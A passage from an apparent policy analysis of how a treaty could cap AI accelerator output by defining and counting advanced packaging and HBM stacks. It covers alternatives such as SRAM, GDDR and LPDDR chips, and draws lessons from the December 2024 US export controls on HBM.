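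A CoWoS cap would miss contractors' work only when they do the whole packaging process. If TSMC bonds the dies to an interposer and ASE mounts the result on a substrate, TSMC's records already include the package. The 466,000 wafers forecast for the contractors in 2027 are mostly for server CPUs, but a line that can attach one large die to fine wiring could probably switch to accelerators if it had the dies and HBM. Amkor is also expanding its own advanced packaging programmes, and Intel has set up EMIB at one of Amkor's plants, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce.

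Toyo Keizai's *〈総額5兆円規模〉台湾の半導体後工程に巨額設備投資額* puts the combined 2026 investment of six big packaging and testing contractors at about $19 billion. ASE and the Taiwanese testing company KYEC account for about $12 billion, which leaves $7 billion for Amkor, Taiwan's Powertech and two Chinese companies, JCET and Tongfu. The total covers all kinds of packaging and testing, so it sets only a loose upper limit on what JCET and Tongfu, China's two largest contractors, are spending on packages with HBM. JCET was already expanding a competitor to CoWoS in 2023. A treaty that included China could cover these Chinese plants with the same wording as any others, but if China did not join, inspectors could not enter them.

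### Interposers that change form or disappear

I-Connect007's *Too Important to Ignore* forecasts pilot production of CoPoS, TSMC's panel process, in 2026 and volume production around 2029. ASE may reach volume production sooner. Its chief executive said in June that its first large panel-level packaging would enter mass production by the end of the year, according to TechNews' *吳田玉：日月光首個大型面板級封裝年底量產* (2026).

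Intel has shown a test package 240 mm square, with room for about 67 reticles. Ahmad and colleagues saw the sample and found it severely warped, so a product of that size is probably some way off. No wafer-based package could match it, because the largest square that fits on a 300 mm wafer is 212 mm across.

Wafer-scale packaging makes the interposer as large as the wafer. For SoW-X, TSMC builds wiring across a whole wafer and then places the chips on it, SemiWiki explains. For SoW-P, it places the chips first. I-Connect007 expects SoW-X around the end of the decade. A cap on the number of packages would count one of these wafers as a single package, although it takes up as much space as 16 B300 packages. A cap on interposer area would still count the wafer's full area. Cerebras's processors are wafer-scale in a different sense, since each is one uncut wafer of logic that holds its own memory.

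Stacking memory on the processor could remove the interposer between them. World Journal reports that Lee Seok-hee, a former SK Hynix chief executive now at Intel, says the industry is paying attention to stacking DRAM directly on the computing die. The connections would run vertically and be much shorter than in current packages. A treaty limited to logic and memory placed "side by side" would not cover such a chip, even though it might have more memory bandwidth than anything made with CoWoS.

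### How quickly customers would switch

Koopmanschap and Barten write that CoWoS has "no current alternative at comparable scale or yield". That still fairly described production in late 2026, when Intel had just started making nine-reticle packages and TSMC already reported high yields on its largest ones. Because the claim covers only current production, it is a weaker basis for a treaty meant to last several years.

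The CoWoS shortage offers some evidence of how customers would respond to a cap. Intel's John Pitzer said in late 2025 that the shortage had caused the first surge in demand for EMIB, and that customers later became interested in the technology itself, according to TrendForce. Google reportedly cut its 2026 TPU target by a million units because it could not get enough CoWoS capacity, and reports that it had chosen EMIB-T followed months later. A cap limited to CoWoS would make a temporary shortage permanent and give customers a stronger reason to switch to other packaging.

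Switching takes time, however. CoWoS ran short in 2023, and EMIB-T will not reach high volume until 2027. Some of that delay arose because Intel had to develop the process and qualify each maker's HBM, work that will benefit the next designer to switch. MediaTek, which reportedly designs the new TPU for Google, already says it can use either CoWoS or EMIB-T for very large custom chips.

### A functional definition

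A treaty could cover all of these suppliers by describing the package instead of naming the process. For example, it could cover any package that connects at least 300 mm² of logic to stacked DRAM with a bandwidth of at least 1 terabyte per second. Both figures would be totals for the package, so splitting a large logic die into several small ones would not exempt it. The rule would apply to any kind of connection, including bridges, polymer wiring and vertical bonds.

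The definition refers to stacked DRAM because what counts as "HBM" is becoming less clear. An industry standard fixes the interface between an ordinary HBM stack and the processor. Marvell has designed a custom version with the same DRAM dies but a different base die, which takes over some of the processor's work and has its own interface. This interface uses half as many data connections at twice the speed, and Marvell's example runs them through polymer wiring 2 micrometres wide. A treaty that defined HBM by a standard interface, a minimum number of wires or a silicon interposer would miss this design. Custom designs may soon become more common, as NVIDIA has announced custom HBM for Feynman, a future GPU generation.

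The table compares this definition with a cap that names only CoWoS.

| Product | Cap naming CoWoS | Functional definition |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 | Covered | Covered |
| Google TPU packaged with EMIB-T | Not covered | Covered |
| Intel Clearwater Forest server CPU, with EMIB | Not covered | Not covered |
| Xilinx 7V2000T, a programmable chip from 2012 | Covered | Not covered |
| Network switch with CoWoS but no HBM | Covered | Not covered |
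| Fujitsu A64FX scientific processor | Covered | Covered |
| Accelerator with ordinary memory on the circuit board | Not covered | Not covered |

Adding more trade names to the list would cover the TPU, but also far too many other products. Intel says it has shipped more than 150 million units with EMIB or Foveros, and most of its recent PC and server processors use one or both. The functional definition excludes these products unless they also have fast stacked memory.

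Inspectors could apply most of the definition without seeing a circuit design, by measuring the logic dies and counting the memory stacks before the package is sealed. For bandwidth, the treaty should use the highest speed at which the memory maker has qualified the part, so that a company gains nothing by declaring a lower speed.

### What else the definition would cover

Scientific processors are the clearest false positives. TSMC's list of CoWoS products includes the A64FX, which Fujitsu built for supercomputers, and NEC's Aurora vector processor. The A64FX has four stacks of HBM2, an early generation of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC lists a memory bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second for another product with four stacks. A blanket exemption for scientific processors would be risky because accelerator makers could claim that their products were for science.

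Many network switches would not be covered because they have no HBM, including designs that use CoWoS only to put optical connections beside the switching chip. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* describes one such package in development. But some routers use HBM to hold data waiting to be sent. In 2021 the Taiwanese design company GUC tested a CoWoS platform for AI and networking chips in which each HBM3 connection carried 7.2 gigabits per second. With 1,024 connections, one stack would provide 0.92 terabytes per second, just under the limit. Two years later GUC had a version running at 8.6 gigabits per second per connection, or 1.10 terabytes per second per stack. A router with a single stack could therefore come under the treaty just by using newer memory.

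The next generations of HBM make this problem worse. An HBM4E stack with 2,048 connections running at 16 gigabits per second each would deliver 4.1 terabytes per second, more than all five stacks in an H100. If negotiators raised the limit enough to allow that stack, they would also allow the H100 and similar chips. Programmable chips, or FPGAs, pose the same problem. The Xilinx chip of 2012 had four pieces of logic on its interposer and no HBM, but some later FPGAs have HBM and would cross the limit as HBM gets faster.

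The rule needs a bandwidth limit to exclude PCs and phones. Manufacturers often place a phone's memory on top of its processor, and that memory can consist of stacked DRAM dies, so a rule about "logic joined to stacked memory" could apply to hundreds of millions of phones. Phones have memory bandwidth far below 1 terabyte per second, but the most powerful desktop chips are close. Apple rates its M3 Ultra, which has memory in the same package as the processor, at 819 gigabytes per second. Intel's Kaby Lake-G, a 2017 laptop chip and one of the first EMIB products, also used HBM.

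A treaty could handle these cases by requiring companies to declare every package that meets the definition, but counting each one towards the cap in proportion to its computing speed. Makers of routers and scientific processors would still have to file declarations, but a router chip might use almost none of the allowance. False positives would then create paperwork without restricting output, although someone would still have to verify the declared speeds.

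### Designs just below the limits

The area limit is easy to avoid because a package must exceed both limits to be covered. A package with 290 mm² of logic would fall outside the definition however fast its memory was, and three of them would have slightly more logic than one H100. Sending data between the packages would reduce performance somewhat. A limit of 100 mm² would make splitting the logic this way far less attractive. It would wrongly cover few additional chips, since the bandwidth limit already excludes most ordinary ones.

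Staying under the bandwidth limit would reduce performance more. An H100 with 0.99 terabytes per second instead of 3.35 could generate only about 16 tokens per second for a single user of the 30-billion-weight model described earlier, down from 56. Large training runs would slow down less. A treaty aimed mainly at training might therefore need a lower bandwidth limit, which would require more routers and PC chips to be declared.

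### What no packaging rule can reach

A cap that defines packaging by function can still cover an accelerator that moves from TSMC to Intel or ASE, but not one without high-bandwidth memory. Such a chip can sit in an ordinary package, with conventional memory chips around it on the circuit board as in a gaming card, so it has no dense packaging to count.

Designs that mix HBM with conventional memory fall between these cases. According to Ahmad and colleagues, AMD's upcoming MI450 will support LPDDR, the memory used in phones and laptops, to add capacity beyond its HBM. The chip remains covered as long as its HBM exceeds the bandwidth limit, but designers could gradually move more of the memory outside the package. Extending the definition to chips with only conventional memory would bring in gaming cards and many server processors, and inspectors would again have to judge each chip by its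 computing speed. How much computing power could be built outside the cap this way depends on how well an accelerator can work without HBM.

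## Memory alternatives: accelerators that use little or no HBM

How well an accelerator works without HBM depends mainly on the task's arithmetic intensity, which *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) defines as the number of operations divided by the number of bytes loaded. Tasks with high arithmetic intensity lose little speed when memory is slow, while those with low intensity slow down almost in proportion to the drop in memory bandwidth.

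### The roofline limit

The roofline model gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a task:

speed = min(peak speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The two limits meet at the chip's ridge point, which is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Workloads that do fewer operations per byte than this are limited by bandwidth, and those that do more are limited by arithmetic speed. The H100's ridge point is the 295 operations per byte given earlier, while *GQLA* (2026) gives about 31 for a version of the H20.

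One step inside a large language model might use a square matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, with each weight taking up two bytes. In training, the chip might multiply this matrix by 8,192 tokens at once. When the chip writes text for a single user, it multiplies the matrix by one token. On an H100, the two cases look like this.

| | Training, 8,192 tokens | Writing text, 1 token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.1 trillion | 134 million |
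| Bytes moved | 403 million | 134 million |
| Operations per byte | 2,731 | 1 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 1,112 microseconds | 0.14 microseconds |
| Time for the memory | 120 microseconds | 40 microseconds |

In the training case, the memory is busy about a tenth of the time, so cutting the H100's bandwidth to a sixth would not slow this step. For a single token, halving the bandwidth would halve the speed.

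Real training needs more bandwidth than the example suggests. The calculation assumes the chip moves each number once, but its on-chip memory is too small for that, so it rereads parts of the matrices. Training also includes steps that do only an operation or two on each number, such as updating the weights. In addition, many recent models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. If an expert of this size received 256 of the 8,192 tokens, its intensity would fall to about 241, slightly below the H100's ridge.

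Running a model has two phases. During prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt, and during decode, it writes the answer token by token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) places prefill near or beyond the ridge, much like training, and decode at one or two operations per byte for a single user.

Long conversations add a lot to memory traffic. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the minimum time per token as the bytes of weights plus the bytes of stored conversation data, divided by memory bandwidth. A model with 8 billion weights might store 131 kilobytes per token of conversation, or 13 GB at 100,000 tokens, which is nearly as much as its 16 GB of weights.

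### What the alternatives offer

The table compares the peak ratings of two HBM accelerators with those of five products without HBM. The last column gives the time a chip needs to read its whole memory once, which is also the minimum time per token for a single user of a model that fills the memory.

| Product | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | HBM | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms |
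| NVIDIA Rubin | HBM | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPU | SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 0.003 ms |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 gaming card | GDDR | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 18 ms |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 server card | GDDR | 96 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 60 ms |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | LPDDR | 128 GB | 0.55 TB/s | 234 ms |

The bandwidth figure for Rubin is the lower of two that NVIDIA has published. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), the company cut the listed bandwidth from 22 TB/s in September without announcing the change.

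### SRAM: very fast and very small

SRAM is memory made from transistors on the logic die itself. It is much faster than any separate memory chip because data travels only a short distance, but it takes up a lot of silicon. On TSMC's 5 nm process, one bit of SRAM covers about 0.021 square micrometres. Storing the H100's 80 GB in SRAM would take at least 13,400 mm², more than sixteen times the area of the H100's die, before counting wiring or control circuits. The SRAM cell barely shrank between the 5 nm and 3 nm processes.

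Groq, a start-up, built its processors around SRAM and sold fast text generation. In 2024 it ran a model with 70 billion weights on 576 chips without any HBM. NVIDIA then licensed the technology and hired Groq's founder in a deal that Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) puts at $20 billion. The deal's first product is the Groq 3 LPU, which NVIDIA sells in racks of 256 under the name LPX. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the rack was in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud to adopt it, but gave no unit volumes.

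The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured LPX at 3,400 output tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-weight model, with a 100,000-token context. NVIDIA describes this as four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that LPX was tested on a private system before release, while the competitors' figures come from live services with paying customers. LPX is probably still faster than HBM-based chips for a single user, since an H100 could not exceed about 54 tokens per second on this model even with an empty context, but its fourfold lead over the nearest alternative may shrink.

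The weak point is memory capacity. A rack holds 128 GB of SRAM, enough for two copies of the 31-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight and little else. A 1 TB model would need eight racks, or about 2,000 chips, whereas four Rubins could hold it.

NVIDIA therefore uses LPX alongside its HBM chips. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) describes a setup in which GPUs process the prompt and handle attention, the part of text generation that draws on earlier text in the conversation, while LPUs do most of the remaining work. The article adds that total output becomes less efficient as more of the work moves to the LPUs. Companies that want the most tokens per watt and can tolerate some delay are still better off with GPUs alone.

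The rack still provides substantial uncounted computing power. ServeTheHome gives its 8-bit speed as 315 petaflops, about the same as 159 H100s. A cap on HBM would cover the GPUs in a mixed system but not the rack.

Cerebras's wafer-sized processors take the same approach further. The WSE-3 has 50 times as many transistors as an H100 but only a little over half as much memory. Cerebras has sold it since 2024. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to take 750 MW of Cerebras capacity in stages through 2028, which it wants for fast responses rather than training. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rough conversion of 10 MW to 10,000 H100s, 750 MW would power about 750,000 H100s.

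### GDDR: the likeliest substitute in training

GDDR, the conventional memory on gaming cards, is much cheaper per gigabyte than HBM but considerably slower, as Tom's Hardware notes.

GDDR's lower bandwidth matters for text generation on a single card. *RooflineBench* (2026) treats memory bandwidth as the main bottleneck on cards such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090. GDDR seems less of a limitation for training. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 server card, which uses the same generation of technology as the B200, is rated at about 500 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP/s. Both its rated speed and its bandwidth are roughly half those of an H100. Its ridge point, the ratio of compute to bandwidth, is therefore about 313 operations per byte, close to the H100's 295, so a training task that keeps an H100 busy would probably keep this card busy too. The card also has 16 GB more memory than the H100.

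The larger handicap is slow communication between chips. H100s in the same server exchange data over links rated at 900 GB/s each, while the RTX PRO 6000 relies on a standard slot rated at 128 GB/s. Chips training a large model must constantly exchange partial results, so slow links leave them idle. This limitation comes from NVIDIA's design of the card rather than from GDDR, so a company that wanted to evade an HBM cap could add faster links.

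NVIDIA has already designed a more powerful GDDR accelerator, Rubin CPX, which it announced in September 2025 as a chip for reading long prompts. NVIDIA rated it at 30 petaflops in its 4-bit format and gave it 128 GB of GDDR7. NVIDIA advertises 50 petaflops for Rubin, which uses HBM and has two large logic dies where CPX had one, so CPX was rated slightly higher per die.

NVIDIA's Rubin CPX has not reached the market. The chip was missing from NVIDIA's March 2026 presentation, where Groq's processors seemed to have taken its place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). PC Gamer relayed a Korean report that suppliers had seen no orders for the chip's circuit boards or GDDR7 memory. More recently, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said that CPX would return in the first quarter of 2027 with HBM4 instead of GDDR7, according to Hardwareluxx's *Mit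 HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026).

If Kuo is right, NVIDIA moved this product towards HBM during a severe HBM shortage. That is some evidence that customers value HBM even for a task that needs relatively little bandwidth. Another possible explanation is that GDDR7 had become hard to get. According to MegaObzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года*, TrendForce finds that AI chips now drive most of the demand for GDDR7, and that memory makers limit its production because they use their advanced capacity for server memory.

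### LPDDR and high-bandwidth flash

LPDDR costs less and draws less power than HBM. Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra, an inference card already on the market, has 128 GB of LPDDR but only a sixth of the H100's memory bandwidth. In October 2025 Qualcomm announced a successor, the AI200, with 768 GB per card, for sale in 2026. The Saudi company Humain said it would deploy 200 MW of Qualcomm's new systems. Intel announced its own inference card, Crescent Island, the same month. It has 160 GB of LPDDR5X, and Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026.

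Cards like these can hold a large model cheaply and serve users who do not mind waiting. They could also take over a good deal of work from HBM chips when each read of the weights serves many users. But each user's stored conversation must still be read from slow memory, so long conversations would be very slow.

High-bandwidth flash is at an earlier stage. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) describes it as a stack of flash dies on a logic base die, connected vertically through the silicon as in HBM. Flash, the storage used in phones and solid-state drives, holds far more data than DRAM in the same area. Sandisk, which introduced the idea in 2025, planned to deliver samples of the memory in the second half of 2026 and expected samples of the first devices using it in early 2027.

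*FLINT* (2026) proposes a design that uses this flash and estimates that it would generate 1.5 to 3.1 times as many tokens per GPU as a system with HBM alone. The gain comes from spreading a model over fewer GPUs. With HBM alone and one request at a time, the GPUs spent 74–85% of their time waiting for the slowest one. For one model that uses all its weights for every token, the flash design needed 64% more energy. Adding an ordinary solid-state drive to HBM instead made the system hundreds of times slower than HBM alone.

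Flash is unsuitable as the main memory for training because its cells wear out after a few thousand to a hundred thousand rewrites, depending on the type, and training rewrites every weight at each step. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of up to 16 million, which implies roughly a million steps.

The functional definition proposed earlier covers logic joined to stacked DRAM. It would exclude a package with stacked flash and no DRAM stack, even though the assembly methods are much the same. Changing "stacked DRAM" to "stacked memory" would close this gap. The definition already covers DRAM stacked directly on the processor, which Micron plans to sell as vertical HBM, according to Asianet Newsable's *Micron Says Rival DRAM Design Has ‘Fundamental Problems’*. But an inspector who counted only the stacks beside the processor would undercount that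 design's memory.

### Training without HBM

In 2023, Cerebras used sixteen of its wafer-scale systems, which have no HBM, to train a language model with 13 billion weights. The systems kept the weights in external memory and streamed them onto the wafers one layer at a time. The run took about 2 × 10²² operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly two thousand times as many. The Cerebras run shows that the method works, but it gives little evidence about whether a company could train a frontier model this way.

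Groq's processors would need the same streaming method if anyone adapted them for training. Meta trained its 405-billion-weight model on about 16,000 H100s, with a total of 1,280 TB of HBM. LPX racks with the same total 8-bit speed would have about 13 TB of SRAM. Training usually needs around 16 bytes for each weight and its associated numbers, so Meta's model would fill half of the SRAM before the chips stored any intermediate results. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* (2026) also lists 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 in each rack, which could hold much more than the SRAM but would be far slower.

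GDDR cards need no such change of method. If RTX PRO 6000 cards reached 30% of their rated speed, in 90 days about 33,000 of them could perform as many operations as Meta's run used. If slow links held them to 10%, the number would rise to about 98,000. A large company or a government could acquire either number. These utilisation rates are assumptions, and whether an HBM cap could stop a determined developer depends mainly on the actual rate.

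### HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same fabs

Memory makers use the same kinds of machines to produce HBM dies and ordinary DRAM dies, and can shift capacity between the two. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*, reports that in July the two companies were directing their flexible capacity to server memory while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised customers. 卜 (2026), in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*, cites a Samsung executive's forecast that HBM will rise from about 20% of the industry's DRAM wafer capacity to nearly 30% in 2027. Samsung is expected to go from about 180,000 HBM wafers a month to 250,000.

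HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, mainly because each die needs room for vertical connections and a very wide interface, and because the maker loses good dies when a stack fails. If each added layer has a 99% chance of bonding correctly, 11% of twelve-layer stacks will fail. According to Otto's *Micron* (2026), Micron told investors in May 2026 that the ratio rises with each generation. Dafinchi's *MU* (2025) summarises an earlier call in which the company expected the ratio to rise from above three towards four with HBM4.

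The rising ratio could help a cap on HBM wafers by keeping the gigabytes of HBM per wafer steadier than the pace of improvement in ordinary memory suggests. Micron expects its next DRAM process to fit around 25% more bits on a wafer. With a constant ratio, the gigabytes of HBM per wafer would also rise by 25%, but if the ratio went from three to four at the same time, they would fall by about 6%.

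### Where an inspector would have to count

An inspector at the start of a memory line would struggle to tell HBM wafers from ordinary DRAM wafers, but several later steps distinguish them. The HBM maker etches holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It grinds the wafer thin, adds tiny solder bumps, stacks the dies on a base die and tests the finished stack.

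Base dies are a more reliable marker of HBM than the vias alone, which memory makers also use in some large server memory modules. SK Hynix turned to TSMC for its HBM4 base dies, and Micron plans to do the same for HBM4E. Each stack has one base die, so inspectors could compare those companies' stack counts with TSMC's records. The check would be weaker for Samsung, which makes its own base dies.

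The most practical place to count is therefore the final test of the stack, with a record of each stack's layers and gigabytes. Inspectors would not need to follow ordinary DRAM wafers if they could confirm that no stacking line existed elsewhere in the plant. If they instead counted wafers at the start of the line, a maker could declare a batch as server memory and change its plans before printing the first layer that distinguishes HBM from server memory.

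### What happens to the wafers a cap sets free

Under a cap on HBM, DRAM makers could use the freed capacity to make ordinary memory. If HBM takes 20% of the industry's wafers and a treaty halves its output, ordinary memory's share can grow from 80% to 90%, which is one eighth more wafers. At the 30% HBM share forecast for 2027, the same cut would allow ordinary memory to grow by about a fifth. DRAM makers could use some of the extra wafers to make GDDR7 and LPDDR for accelerators outside the cap.

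Suppose a cap prevents the production of one B300. The wafer area used for its 288 GB of HBM could produce about 864 GB of ordinary server DRAM. GDDR7 is probably less dense, and if it needs 50% more area per gigabyte, the same wafer area would produce 576 GB. That is enough for six RTX PRO 6000 cards with a combined speed of 3,000 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 2,250 trillion for the B300. If memory were the only constraint, the cap would have increased the computing power that industry could build.

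The supply of advanced logic limits this substitution. Six cards need six dies of about 750 mm² each, whereas a B300 has two of about 800 mm² each. Matching the B300's speed takes about twice as much advanced silicon. In 2025 the four large designers used roughly 400,000 wafers of 3–5 nm logic. Replacing half of their output with cards of this type would have required about 200,000 more wafers, or about 5% of world supply, and the designers could have outbid phone makers for that capacity. In late 2026, with 3 nm capacity sold out, getting the extra wafers would be much harder.

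This dependence on logic could weaken. The original CPX design was faster per die than Rubin at 4-bit arithmetic, so a chip designed under an HBM cap would probably waste less silicon than today's graphics cards do. A treaty that capped HBM would therefore need at least to monitor logic wafers, even if it didn't limit them.

### Whether a cap would speed up the alternatives

Designers have first responded to the HBM shortage by using less HBM per chip. NVIDIA announced Rubin Ultra with four logic dies and 1 TB of memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, it has since tested versions with as little as 192 GB. If the smaller version has two dies, as earlier reports suggest, each gigabyte would support about 2.7 times as much logic as in the original plan. SK Hynix reported that some customers are also cutting their stacks from twelve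 layers to eight. However, 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026) cites a TrendForce forecast that the shorter stacks may cost 10–20% more per gigabit in 2027. A cap measured in gigabytes would also encourage designers to use less HBM per chip, which requires no new kind of memory.

Evidence is mixed on whether scarcity pushes companies away from HBM altogether. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up about two thirds of the component cost of leading accelerators by the end of 2025, and TrendForce expects its average price to more than double in 2027. These costs give companies strong reasons to look for alternatives, yet NVIDIA reportedly moved CPX toward HBM, and it presents Groq's technology mainly as a way to get faster responses. Companies expect a shortage to end, so they hesitate to redesign their chips around it, whereas a treaty cap could rule out HBM growth for a decade.

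For running models, the alternatives are already good enough to cause substantial leakage. SRAM systems are in production, LPDDR cards can cheaply serve users who can wait, and GDDR cards can process prompts. Developers could also generate the practice answers for reinforcement learning on SRAM chips and save their HBM chips for updating the weights. For frontier training, GDDR is the main concern. Its main obstacles are slow links and the need for extra logic wafers, and overcoming them doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. NVIDIA originally expected to sell CPX about fifteen months after announcing it, so a company that already had a suitable logic design could probably release a GDDR training chip within two or three years of a cap.

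## Export controls as a test: what happened when HBM was restricted from December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports of HBM to China. The restriction also covered HBM made in foreign factories that rely on American technology, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix. No government has tried to cap HBM production, so these controls are the closest thing to a test of such a cap. Officials had to define HBM in law, decide how to treat memory already joined to a processor, and set a compliance deadline, all of which a treaty body would also have to do.

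Unlike a cap, the controls limited sales to certain countries and left world production free to grow, and HBM sales roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. The controls therefore provide little evidence about whether inspectors could hold SK Hynix or Micron to a fixed output. China also had not agreed to the controls and had strong reasons to evade them, and no inspectors counted parts in Chinese packaging plants. A treaty among willing members might leak less than these controls did.

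### How the December 2024 rule defines HBM

The rule text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Its definition does not list generations such as HBM2 or HBM3. It uses a ratio called memory bandwidth density:

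density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

Under the December 2024 rule, memory counts as HBM if its bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, whether or not it follows the industry standard. The area is that of the stack, or of the package if the stack sits inside one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security said every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded this limit.

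The table applies the formula to four kinds of memory. It uses Epoch AI's standard footprint of 11 by 11 mm for every HBM stack, which is somewhat too large for older stacks, and a package size of about 12 by 14 mm for the GDDR7 chip.

| Memory | Bandwidth, GB/s | Area, mm² | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack in a B300 | 1,000 | 121 | 8.3 |
| Stack in an H100 | 670 | 121 | 5.5 |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 121 | 2.1 |
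| GDDR7 chip on an RTX 5090 | 112 | 168 | 0.7 |

GDDR7's bandwidth density would have to about triple before the rule covered it, so the limit can probably stay where it is for some years. The bureau chose to limit density rather than bandwidth because a designer could avoid a bandwidth limit by using more stacks, each smaller, at little extra cost. Smaller stacks don't avoid a density limit, because halving both the area and the bandwidth of a stack leaves its density unchanged.

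An inspector in a memory plant could apply this test without knowing which processor a stack was for. The test's weak point is the speed figure, because the rule specifies the highest theoretical speed for processors, but the note on memory has no such instruction. An H100 stack with a declared speed of 240 GB/s, a little over a third of its real speed, would fall below the limit. None of the leaks that SemiAnalysis or Epoch AI describe involved a stack redesigned or relabelled in this way, so the definition itself seems to have held.

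Exporters apply to the bureau for licences. It normally grants them for plants in China owned by companies based outside China and the other countries under US arms embargoes, and normally refuses Chinese companies. Because the rule does not set a quantity, the controls tested a definition of HBM but not a unit for counting it.

### Memory already joined to a processor

The HBM rule no longer applies to a stack once it shares a package with a logic die and the package's main function is processing. The base die under each stack does not trigger this exemption; if it did, every stack would be exempt.

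Officials judge the finished package by its computing speed instead. They score it by multiplying its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operand. A data centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Chips with lower scores can need one too, depending on their score per square millimetre of logic. The H100 scores about 15,800. The H20 scores 2,368, or 2.9 per square millimetre, just under the rule's lowest limits. Those limits are a score of 2,400 for chips of that density, and 3.2 per square millimetre for chips that score at least 1,600.

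NVIDIA made the H20 for the Chinese market, and each one has six stacks of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 350,000 H20s in the last quarter of 2024 and about the same number in the next quarter, or about 2.1 million stacks a quarter. The HBM rule did not apply to any of these stacks. The United States restricted the H20 separately in April 2025.

The bureau argued that controls on the finished chip are enough to deal with the memory inside it. That is reasonable if the buyer wants to use the chip, but not if the buyer wants it for the memory. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that after the rule took effect, companies supplied China with HBM in packages whose chips did not work. They say they exposed the scheme privately in January 2025 and later in public. Partly because the revenue of the companies involved returned to normal,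 they believe this trade then stopped, but they do not rule out other routes.

A production cap that counted only finished accelerators above some speed would have the same gap as the US rule, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) packaged in slow or broken chips could go uncounted. A cap could avoid this gap by counting each HBM stack at the memory maker's final test, before anyone packages it.

### A stack count in the licence rules

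The December rule also created a small exception that works much like the material balance described earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies from the United States and partner countries send some HBM to packaging plants in China without a licence. The memory must have a density below 3.3, which allows HBM2 but not the stacks in an H100. The exporter must ship the memory directly to the packaging plant, and the company that designed the chip must buy it itself, so sales to distributors do not qualify.

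If the plant's owner comes from the United States or a listed partner country, the plant only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the HBM units inside and compares the total with the number sent. If the two numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before passing on the chips or sending more memory to the designer or the plant. If it cannot, it has 60 days to report the quantities and an explanation to the bureau.

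This is useful evidence that a government considers stack counting practical, at least in principle. But the 1% tolerance looks too tight. A plant with a packaging yield of 97% would return 97,000 of every 100,000 stacks in working chips, so ordinary scrap would be three times the tolerance. The exception does not mention failed packages, so exporters would presumably have to ask for scrap records or the failed packages themselves. The bureau expected about ten discrepancy reports a year, so it probably expected the trade to be small.

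### The rush before the deadline

Although the rule took effect on 2 December 2024, companies had until 31 December to comply with its HBM restrictions. Shipments already on their way by 6 January 2025 could still arrive until 3 February. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between announcement and enforcement. That was more than half of the 11.4 million it supplied directly, and other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had HBM to sell because it had struggled to win Western accelerator customers.

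Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI accelerator in 2025, uses eight stacks of HBM. Seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei made that year.

Epoch AI converts the shipments into dollars by assuming that most were older 16 GB stacks, because Huawei's Ascend 910B gets its 64 GB from four stacks. Seven million such stacks hold 112 million GB, worth $1.3–1.7 billion at $12–15 per gigabyte. This estimate is derived from SemiAnalysis's figure, so it does not confirm that figure. Better support comes from the share of world HBM supply that Epoch AI cannot attribute to the four big US designers, which fell from 36% ($2.65 billion) in the last quarter of 2024 to 15% (about $940 million) in the next. The December shipments would account for between half and two thirds of the $2.65 billion.

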